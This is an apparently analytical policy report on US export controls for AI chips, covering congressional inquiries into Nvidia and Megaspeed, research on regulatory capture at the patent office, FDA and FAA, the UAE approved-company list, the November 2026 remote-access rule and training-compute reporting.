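Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). These changes may improve Nvidia's checks on buyers, but they cannot replace government rules about whose calls officials take.

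### The congressional inquiries

Leaders of two House committees questioned Jensen Huang for about 11 hours on 1 December 2026 and questioned Teter the next day. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Teter contradicted Huang in several places. Meeks said that the White House had told Teter to be "thoughtful" in his testimony. Meeks took this as an attempt to influence what Teter said.

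Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips, but acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Trump wrote the same day that Congress should end its inquiry if it found nothing.

Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, has ordered Commerce to keep all its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed, and has told Nvidia to do the same. Lutnick agreed to testify, withdrew, and agreed again after Scott threatened a subpoena. His public hearing is due on 17 December. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Warren is expected to chair the committee, so the inquiry will probably continue. Scott has also summoned Kessler, who can say what he told Teter by phone and when the Justice Department asked his agents to stop.

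## Patents, medicines and aircraft: how deadlines and applicants shift approvals

Researchers need more than one supplier's email to a few agents to measure whether companies generally change what an agency decides. They need thousands of similar decisions and some later sign of which were wrong. They have found both at the US patent office and the US medicines regulator, whose examiners, like export-licensing officers, work mostly from documents the applicant supplies.

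### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. A few companies with a lot at stake can organise easily, while members of the public, who each lose a little, rarely do. Engstrom (2013) contrasts this account with newer theories of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry gets officials to think as it does.

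Capture is easy to allege whenever an agency does something a company likes. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, thinks the 2010 BP oil spill suggests a clear case, because regulators failed badly and the companies had considerable influence over them, but he warns that other cases are harder to judge. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture must say what the public interest required, show that regulation repeatedly moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. By this test, Nvidia's contact with the Megaspeed investigators is evidence that a company acted, but not that a decision changed.

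Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how an agency can also lose control of a decision when companies send it more complicated material than its staff can handle. US administrative law does not limit how much participants may submit, so they tend to submit too much, and Wagner argues that only well-informed insiders can then follow what the agency is doing. She calls this information capture. An application to sell H200 chips to China, with its account of the world's chip-making capacity, could overwhelm a licensing officer in the same way.

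Complicated sales need long applications, so length is not evidence of information capture. Better evidence would be that reviewers check less, or approve more, when an equally risky application is longer. An agency could test this by planting the same errors in long and short versions of a file and counting how many its reviewers find in each.

### Less time for each patent

A US patent examiner spends an average of about 19 hours on an application. In that time the examiner reads it, searches earlier patents and publications for the same idea, writes up any objections and answers the applicant's arguments. The law presumes the application is valid, so an examiner who cannot find and explain a reason to refuse it must grant the patent.

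The patent office gives examiners less time per application as it promotes them. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these reductions to measure the effect of time pressure. They collected more than a million applications that about 9,000 examiners had decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so differences in how generous examiners are by nature do not distort the result. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners do not get the easier ones.

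The hours below are for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. The grant rates cover all fields.

| Pay grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since the lowest grade (percentage points) | Same rise, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
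| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Examiners granted 68% of all applications in the sample. Even on the lower estimate, halving an examiner's time changes the outcome of about one application in ten.

Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners' grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell while they stayed in the same grade. After nine years at GS-14, an examiner's rate was more than five percentage points below its level on arrival, although salaries kept rising within the grade. This pattern counts against the idea that examiners grant more after a promotion because they become lazier with age or feel more secure on a higher salary, rather than because of time. Reduced supervision is a more serious rival explanation, because the last two promotions also let examiners sign decisions without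 a senior colleague. However, grant rates also rose after the earlier promotions, which did not give examiners that authority.

The examiners' working habits also fit the explanation that less time led to more patents. With fewer hours, they searched less and raised fewer obviousness objections, the kind that take longest to prepare. Inventors who received a US patent from a promoted examiner were also less likely to get one for the same invention in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. This is good evidence that some of the extra patents were mistakes. The estimates are weakest for the junior grades, because most examiners leave those grades within a year, and the effect of promotion can be separated from that of experience only for those who stay longer.

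This is not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the applicants did nothing to shorten the examiners' hours. They benefited anyway.

Whether the same thing happens with chip licences depends on the default when a reviewer runs out of time. At BIS, the application usually waits, so a shortage of staff leads to delays more than to careless approvals. But under a 1995 executive order, any other department that makes no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection. An overworked reviewer at Defense or Energy can therefore let a sale through by doing nothing, much like a patent examiner who cannot finish a search. If Congress responded to exporters' complaints by treating overdue applications as approved, a shortage of staff at BIS would also let through applications that nobody had finished checking.

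Revenue can also encourage approvals. Wasserman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that examination fees cover less than half of the patent office's examination costs. The office makes up the difference largely from fees it collects only on patents it grants, so it has a reason to grant more when revenue is short. The 25% duty on H200 chips has a similar effect, though probably a weaker one on licensing officers, because BIS does not keep the money.

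### Examiners and their future employers

Many patent examiners leave to work for the law firms that file applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann asked whether examiners favour those firms while still in government. They linked about a million applications decided from 2001 onwards to the examiners who handled them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

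Patent examiners' grant rate was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them than for other firms. The average grant rate was 63%. The 8.5-point figure adjusts for how generous each examiner was overall and how successful each firm was with other examiners.

An innocent explanation is that an examiner might grant a firm's good applications on merit and later apply to work there because the firm had made a good impression. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this in several ways.

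They first looked at firms the examiner could have joined but did not, in the same postal district as the eventual employer. Examiners' grant rate for these firms was about five points higher. They then compared years with strong and weak private hiring. The advantage for future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in weak ones, as one would expect if examiners took more care not to annoy firms that might hire them. They also looked at where examiners had gone to university before joining the office. Examiners who later left tended to take jobs near their old universities, and had granted more patents to firms there. Examiners who stayed in government showed no such pattern.

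The patents that went to future employers also seem to have been weaker, since later patents cited them 21–27% less often. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but if these firms had just written better applications, their patents should not have been cited less.

The innocent explanation fits the results of these tests poorly, although nobody observed the examiners' motives. Tabakovic and Wollmann emphasise that no explicit bargain is necessary. An examiner may just avoid upsetting a prospective employer.

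The researchers don't conclude that governments should stop officials from taking such jobs. Patents granted by examiners who later left received 6–9% more citations overall than their colleagues' patents, so these examiners may have done good work for the office except where a prospective employer was involved. A ban might also discourage capable people from joining.

*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) points out that evidence from other agencies is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann themselves cite work on bank examiners that tended not to find capture. They also cite a study that found that law firms defending companies against the US securities regulator preferred to hire its harsher prosecutors, so officials can also impress future employers by being tough.

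Either could happen at BIS. Some exporters already pay law firms for their connections at BIS, so there is a market for people who know how the bureau works. The patent examiners had unusual freedom because supervisors mostly approved their decisions without a close look. A chip licence may pass through four departments, so one lenient officer is less likely to decide the outcome. The effect on an average licence is therefore probably smaller than 8.5 points. But only a few companies make the most powerful chips, so an officer can easily guess who might be hiring, and a single approval may cover tens of thousands of chips.

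### Medicines approved just before the deadline

In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, charge drug companies for reviewing their products. In exchange, the FDA accepted deadlines. By 2008 it was promising to decide 90% of new drug applications within ten months, with a six-month target for the most urgent drugs. Company fees paid for about half of the $680 million it expected to spend on reviews that year.

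Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. In the original article, 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline had a severe problem, compared with 3% of the others.

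The FDA could not reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In July 2008 Carpenter published a correction. He admitted that his team had left out "four or five" black box warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15% for 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for 226 others.

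The corrected gap is still threefold, but it is based on only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 had really been approved at some other time, the rates would be about 11% and 7%. This is why Throckmorton's remark matters. Carpenter's team put only 28% of the drugs near a deadline, so they and the FDA evidently grouped the drugs differently.

Difficult drugs could also explain part of the gap. They take longer to review, so more of them may reach the deadline, and they may be riskier whether or not the reviewer hurries.

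Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied a longer series of approvals and again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They also tried matching each such drug with similar ones approved at other times. Data on the FDA's advisory committees suggested to them that the problems arose late in the review, when staff had little time left to agree on warning labels and on how to manage known risks.

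Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, rejected this result too. They said the 2012 data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious differences between drugs. Using a cleaned data set and accounting for more of those differences, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli had answered the first article as an FDA economist, so this was partly an argument between the agency and its critics, but that does not make his figures wrong. A later article, *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, cites studies that associate faster approval with more safety problems. But a fast approval is not necessarily close to a deadline, since it can come well before one.

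Both sides therefore seem to accept that approvals cluster around deadlines. The evidence that this clustering makes medicines more dangerous is much weaker than the patent evidence, because there are only a few hundred drugs and the two sides disagree on how to classify them.

The 2012 article still gives a useful explanation of why a deadline would change an official's behaviour. Missing a deadline brings a quick, visible penalty, such as a smaller budget, whereas the damage from a bad approval may become apparent only years later, if at all. With chips, that damage is even easier to ignore, because a diverted shipment may never be discovered.

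Carpenter and his co-authors define a deadline as a target date plus a penalty for missing it. BIS has a 90-day limit, but some exporters have waited more than a year without any obvious consequence for the bureau, so it is not under the kind of pressure that the FDA was. If Congress tied BIS's funding to its speed, the first work to suffer might be at the end of a review, when the departments decide on a licence's conditions and how to check that the buyer meets them.

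### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that airliners are safe, but it does not have enough engineers to examine every part of a new design, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturers. Boeing has a unit of employees, about 1,500 at the time of the 737 MAX inquiries, who review and approve designs on the FAA's behalf. They owe the FAA an independent judgement, but Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them.

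Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. After an inquiry, the majority staff of the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that there was heavy pressure at Boeing to keep to the production schedule and avoid costly pilot training, and that company employees who represented the FAA had conflicts of interest.

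In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. According to the committee's staff, some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but nobody told the FAA. The staff also criticised FAA managers for siding with Boeing against their own engineers on other safety questions.

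The committee obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives. Of those who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures are high for a survey run by the employer, although people with complaints may have been more likely to reply. The survey also cannot show how often the pressure led anyone to approve something unsafe. In a government survey of FDA medical officers, who did not work for the companies they reviewed, 18% said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations. The questions differed, so the 39% and 18% figures are only loosely comparable.

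Delegation was probably not the only cause of the crashes. Boeing withheld facts that a government engineer would also have needed, and aviation became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees. The evidence about the employer's authority consists of one disaster and one survey, with no comparison group.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who joins such a unit and assign its own specialists to advise these employees. Managers who interfere with their work face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems like MCAS. The Act also limits what the FAA may delegate before it has reviewed new and critical design features itself.

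An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that reduced managers' opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but did not remove them. The reform seems to have changed the organisation, though it is harder to say whether it has changed any approvals.

Chip exporters' compliance staff work under the same kind of authority. Prosecutors allege that senior people at Super Micro had holds on suspicious shipments removed. Its compliance staff had less protection than Boeing's representatives, who had a formal duty to the government and someone at the FAA to call. BIS could give compliance officers at large exporters a named contact and require the exporters to report any hold that a manager overrides. Managers could still hide an override, but they would face much greater legal risk. Another option is to change who pays the checker, which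 researchers have tested with pollution auditors in India.

Failures of delegated checking are hard to hide in aviation. The 737 MAX crashes prompted investigations around the world and a change in the law. By contrast, if an exporter's compliance officer gives in to pressure and the chips end up in a military laboratory, the exporter may hear nothing more about it and so have no reason to change its procedures.

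### Measuring the same effects among licensing officers

None of these studies covers export-licensing officers. The nearest evidence in GAO's report is seven licences with disputed conditions. Defense picked those cases because they had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often pressure changes a decision. Outside researchers could not easily repeat the patent research on export licences, because US law keeps licence applications confidential. BIS would have to do the research itself or give an auditor access to the files.

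BIS processes about 30,500 applications a year, which is more than enough to study whether officers with less time approve more of them. Researchers would need only about 300 applications handled by officers with plenty of time and 300 handled by officers with little to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the approval rate from 68% to 78%. That rise is roughly the effect of halving a patent examiner's time. BIS could assign similar applications to officers at random and record the hours they spend on them, which it does not do now. It could also compare how officers who later joined an exporter or its law firm had treated that company and its competitors.

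Finding out which approvals were wrong would be much harder. Suppose buyers divert 1% of the shipments that officers approve after a full review and 2% of those they approve in a hurry. To have the same chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to establish what happened to about 2,300 shipments of each kind. That would take about two and a half times as many visits as BIS makes worldwide in a year.

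A cheaper check would be for BIS to give a random sample of approved applications to officers who don't know the first decision, have no deadline and will not deal with the applicant again. Frakes and Wasserman did something similar for patents when they checked the American patent office's decisions against those of the European and Japanese offices. If the second officers refused a much larger share of the hurried approvals than of the others, that would be evidence that time pressure was causing officers to approve applications that a careful reviewer would refuse. The second officers would still be reading the applicant's own account, so they could not catch a lie that was consistent throughout.

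## Chips abroad and remote access: approved companies in the Emirates and the November 2026 rule

BIS can also reduce the number of applications its officers read. It can approve a company once, so that the company doesn't need a licence for each shipment of chips, or it can make the seller find out who will use the chips. In July 2026 it approved a list of companies in the United Arab Emirates, and in November a new rule made sellers worldwide responsible for knowing whom their data-centre customers serve.

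### Approving a data centre once

The Data Center Validated End-User programme was the stricter version of one-time approval. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created it in October 2024 by extending an older programme that let vetted foreign companies receive specified goods without individual licences. Data-centre operators had to meet security conditions, keep inventory records of their chips and report to BIS twice a year.

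BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, updated the programme in January 2025. One version of the approval covered operators with sites in many countries. According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, such an operator had to tell BIS 60 days before it moved chips between countries or built in a new one. If its headquarters were in one of a group of favoured countries, it could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside that group. This share was calculated from the combined TPP of all the advanced chips that the operator, its parents and its subsidiaries owned.

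Regular inventories are useful because BIS can check them against records the operator did not write. If an operator reports 10,000 chips in January and exporters' filings show that it received 4,000 more by July, its July inventory should list 14,000, less any it has moved or scrapped. To hide a secret sale of 500 chips, the operator would have to list chips it no longer had, and an inspector could ask to see them.

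In August 2025 BIS withdrew one-time approval from foreign-owned chip factories in China and gave them 120 days to obtain ordinary licences, according to its *News and Updates* (2026). It called the arrangement a "loophole", partly because no American-owned factory in China had the same advantage. Less than a year later it gave companies in the Emirates licence-free access to AI chips.

### The Emirates list

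Under the July rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), BIS still requires a licence for AI chips going to the Emirates but exempts companies on an approved list and Emirati government agencies. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) lists ten companies. Two are Emirati: the AI group G42 and its cloud business, Core42. The other eight are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, whose subsidiaries are covered too.

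Other companies can ask to join. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments have no stated role, though they do in ordinary licensing. BIS says it will consider national security, foreign policy and the applicant's compliance record. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process "undefined".

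The notice explains at length why BIS trusts the Emirates as a country, but not what BIS found when it examined G42 or Core42, whether anyone inspected their data centres, or who their customers were. BIS may have checked all of this privately, but an outsider cannot tell.

BIS also has less to check the approved companies against afterwards. The published list does not require them to keep inventories, report twice a year or give notice before moving chips, and BIS has left the address column blank for G42 and Core42. The intergovernmental agreement or private letters may impose stricter duties that are not on the list. An export control officer based in the Emirates can visit the companies, and the general bans on certain users and uses still apply.

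The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, about nine months after it began. That would be a natural time to review what they had done with the chips, but they will need to apply for renewal only if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. Becoming U.S. companies would give American courts and regulators more power over them, but it would not show where the chips were or who was using them.

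BIS expects the whole rule to spare it about 50 licence applications a year, less than 0.2% of the number it processed in 2025, and to save applicants $950. The list therefore barely reduces its workload. But one application can cover thousands of chips, and BIS loses the chance to ask about them before they are exported.

The November rule kept most of this. Listed companies remain exempt from the licence requirement, but the new controls on renting computing power to Chinese customers apply to them. Other buyers in the Emirates need a licence, with a presumption of approval, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

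### Chips in exchange for investment

The government bases its case for the Emirates mainly on the alliance. The United States designated the country a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and the notice credits it with a key role in the 2026 operation against Iran. The notice also describes the Emirates as a regional leader in export controls and puts its direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion.

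The country is nevertheless the only member of its new group that does not belong to the multilateral export-control regimes, in which supplier countries agree on what to restrict, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

An obvious objection is that the Emirates bought its access. The licence-free approvals carry out an AI agreement of May 2025, and when BIS announced them, it said the Emirates had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. That promise gives the government a reason to approve, as the 25% levy does with H200 sales.

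In the notice, BIS also says that it "intends to favorably review" applications for chips and servers involving MGX, an Emirati investment company. Licensing officers who read this know the expected answer before they see an application. The statement is the clearest sign in the rule that political commitments shaped how BIS would treat a particular company.

None of this proves that anyone acted corruptly or that the approvals were wrong, and it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. A government may reasonably want an ally to finance data centres in the United States as well as in the ally's own country. Written assessments of G42 and Core42, with the Defense Department's opinion attached, would help show whether the approvals were justified. An investment promise cannot replace them because it gives no information about who will use the chips.

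### Eighteen months with an unenforced rule

While BIS was granting these approvals, its written regulations did not match what it enforced. The AI Diffusion Rule had divided countries into tiers, required licences for AI chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some advanced models. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it left the rule's text in the regulations.

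BIS enforced the worldwide licence requirement only for certain destinations and for companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, so exporters had to read its guidance to learn which requirements it was enforcing. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance on those companies. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that the licence requirement applied to them, and to firms with an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever they operated. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule and would focus on new rules.

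The rules on remote access, meaning the use of chips through a cloud service, were even less clear. A 2023 rule restricted chip exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. Many companies took this to cover buying chips but not renting time on them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had once advised that the service of providing computing capacity was outside its regulations. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew partly by renting chips to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

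In November 2026 BIS said that the 2023 restriction had always applied if a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It told violators to come forward, which is a lot to ask of companies that relied on its earlier advice. Sellers that believed rentals were legal had little reason to record who the renters were, so BIS may struggle to find out who rented the chips during those three years.

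Its legal authority is also uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud access, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. WilmerHale notes that the bill has not become law.

### What the November rule requires

The interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are destined for a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP (the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

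An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, to exceed the limit. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 223 B300s, would also exceed it. At about 10 kilowatts each, the 95 H100 servers would draw a little under one megawatt. In its 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit.

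BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as sites that a physical or digital network turns into a single pooled resource. A provider therefore cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between two of its linked sites. But a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of two unrelated providers may still stay below the limit at both.

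It is less clear whether providers must add together the computing power they rent to different customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as computing power provided to "a" restricted company, while WilmerHale refers to access received by "companies". If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H100s, each has 6.3 million TPP and their combined total is 12.7 million. A cautious provider will use the combined total until BIS says otherwise.

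The supplier must obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks, including whether restricted companies own or control any of its customers. It must also consider indirect service, because a licence may be necessary if a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. If the data centre does not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping.

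Liability continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts giving a restricted company more computing power than the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its permission. Operators already exceeding the limit had 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition those licences would lift.

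Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports each month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report covers the parties and their parent companies, the destination and any other end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date.

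Computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products to shoppers, does not count towards the 12 million. The supplier claims this exemption by filing an online report that lists the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks the supplier made. Software that creates new text, images or code does not qualify. Katten found that the exemption contradicts the rule's introduction, which says existing operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

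### One order under the rule

Suppose a server builder sells 2,000 H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, to an American cloud company for its data centre in Malaysia. The order needs no Malaysian licence because the buyer is American, so the builder files a monthly report. It then asks the cloud company who will use the chips.

The cloud company answers that a Singaporean software firm with a Chinese parent will use 700 chips, a Chinese online retailer will use 600 for product recommendations, and customers without Chinese connections will use 400. It says the remaining 300 will be spare. The software firm's chips total 11.1 million TPP and the retailer's are exempt, so the builder can ship without a licence.

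A small change could reverse that result. If the retailer also trains a chatbot on its chips, restricted companies have 1,300 chips between them, or 20.6 million TPP. If the software firm uses another 100 chips at a linked site in Indonesia, its total rises to 12.7 million TPP. Neither change would affect the invoice, the waybill or the monthly report for the Malaysian order.

| Fact that decides whether a licence is needed | Where the information starts | Does BIS depend on a company for it? |
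|---|---|---|
| Chip model, TPP and quantity | Builder | No, it can use data sheets, customs filings and carriers' records |
| The buyer's American parent | Cloud company | No, it can use company registers |
| Who rents the chips | Cloud company | Yes |
| Who owns or controls each renter | Renter | Partly, because registers show owners better than control |
| How many chips each renter can use | Cloud company | Yes |
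| Whether two sites work as one | Cloud company | Yes |
| Whether a renter trains models for someone else | Renter | Yes |
| Whether the retailer only runs a recommender system | Retailer | Yes |
| Any later change of customer or use | Cloud company or renter | Yes |

BIS may never see most of this information. The builder has to keep the customer details and be able to produce them, but where no licence is needed, it doesn't have to send them with an application. The monthly report goes to BIS automatically, though National Law Review's list of its contents doesn't include serial numbers. The builder already has those, and adding them to the report would give inspectors the independent list they need for sampling.

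### Silence and false answers

The presumption of knowledge gives sellers less reason to avoid asking questions, because a seller that goes ahead without answers from a data centre takes on the risk itself. A data centre that refuses to answer should therefore find it harder to buy chips.

But the presumption applies only when a data centre refuses to name its customers, so a convincing false list would not trigger it. The seller wants the sale and may have no obvious reason to doubt the list. Prosecutors say the buyer in the Super Micro case supplied plenty of paperwork. The rule could also penalise an honest provider whose contracts or local law prevent it from naming its customers to a hardware supplier. Letting such a provider show its customer list to an independent auditor instead would solve that problem while still requiring disclosure.

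The legal cap on fines limits how far BIS can rely on deterrence. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, a maker of chip-making equipment, about $252 million for illegal shipments to China worth $126 million. This was the legal maximum, twice the value of the transaction. A seller with a 10% profit margin could therefore be fined 20 times its profit and lose the profit too. By the deterrence formula, BIS would have to catch more than one violation in 21 to make cheating unprofitable. With a 50% margin, it would have to catch more than one in five. To find violations that often, it would need evidence from inside the data centres.

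### Auditing the capacity a provider has sold

An audit of a cloud provider's capacity can test several facts that BIS otherwise has to take on trust. The auditor uses the number of installed chips to calculate how many hours they could have run, then checks that the records account for every hour as a customer's job, the provider's own use, maintenance or idle time.

The 2,000 chips in Malaysia provide 1.44 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, of which the 300 spare chips account for 216,000. If the cloud company secretly lets the Singaporean firm use the spare chips, the firm has 1,000 chips, which puts it over the limit. To hide this, the cloud company can leave those jobs off the firm's bill, but it must also remove them from the scheduling logs and explain the electricity use. At 10 kilowatts for eight chips, 300 busy chips draw about 375 kilowatts, out of 2,500 for the whole order.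 The discrepancy would be smaller because idle servers also use some power. However, the electricity company has its own copy of the meter readings.

The auditor can also trace payments. If an hour on one chip cost $2, a month's use of the 300 chips would cost $432,000. Somebody has to pay for it, perhaps through an inflated consulting invoice or another company in the same group. An auditor who sees only the data centre's accounts could miss such a payment, so the audit should include related companies.

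The auditor needs each customer's largest allocation at any one time as well as monthly totals, because the limit concerns how much computing power a customer can use. A customer that used 1,500 chips for ten days and none for the other twenty would have a monthly average of only 500. The auditor also needs the records of linked sites. Avellar and Grunewald's proposal that providers share information would help with customers who spread their work among unrelated companies.

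A capacity audit is weaker evidence of who the customer really is. The Singaporean firm may pay its bills, use the number of chips it declared and still be training a model for somebody else. Checking that would require seeing its contracts and knowing where its finished models go.

The recommender exemption is hard to check for a similar reason. Software that suggests products to shoppers should be busiest when people are shopping, while a steady job on hundreds of chips for several weeks looks more like training a large model. But companies train recommender systems too, so an auditor could use the pattern only to decide which customers to question. For a firm answer, the auditor would have to inspect the software, which customers may refuse to allow in order to protect trade secrets.

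The law firms' accounts of the November rule do not mention any requirement for such audits. Katten advises data-centre owners to write audit rights into their contracts, but a company may be slow to audit a customer it profits from. BIS could require an audit as a condition of the licences that existing operators had to obtain by February. It has punished Applied Materials in a similar way, through a settlement that included several audits of the company's export compliance. BIS would also have to decide who was qualified to carry out the cloud audits.

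### Who wrote the November rule

BIS announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff. It is strange for an agency to say that others wrote its own regulation. WilmerHale reads the statement as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

Kessler's July testimony fits that reading only loosely, since he did promise new rules of some kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also publicly blamed Commerce for leaving Megaspeed off the Entity List. Or the White House may simply have wanted credit for a tough rule. Either way, the main policy choices were apparently made by people outside the agency that has to apply them.

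BIS still has wide discretion. It will judge applications case by case, and Legal 500 notes that it has not said which factors it will consider. If its leaders dislike the rule, they can approve most applications and seldom ask sellers for their customer records. Even leaders who support the rule need staff to read the monthly reports and process applications for five more countries, and BIS has lost at least 15 licensing officers. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, so it can still explain how to count several customers together and whether recommender systems need a licence.

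## Reports of training compute to the US government and the EU AI Office

A compute report covers how much computing a developer uses to train a model. The US government tried to collect such reports between 2023 and 2025 and then stopped. The European Union now requires them for the largest models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that fail to report.

### The American attempt

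In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most capable AI models or owning very large computing clusters. On 26 January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified. That September it published a notice in the Federal Register (2024) proposing regular reports.

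The proposal had two triggers. One was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The other was a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second and links between its machines faster than 300 gigabits a second. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so about 101,000 would exceed the cluster limit. BIS did not specify a number format. If it counted 8-bit operations, half as many chips would be enough. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

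Companies would have emailed BIS every quarter about such activities and any they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. Companies would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. BIS estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined.

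The six-month outlook was important because a company could start and finish a large run between two reporting dates. A cluster just over the limit, working at 40% of its maximum speed, could complete 10^26 operations in 29 days. The outlook would have required the company to report its plan beforehand.

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the armed forces. It justified the reports as a way to learn whether the defence industry could get reliable AI models. The Act let the government demand records by subpoena, inspect a company's books and premises, and take sworn testimony. These powers are much stronger than those BIS officers have at a foreign warehouse. However, BIS did not propose an inspection programme or ask companies to attach supporting records.

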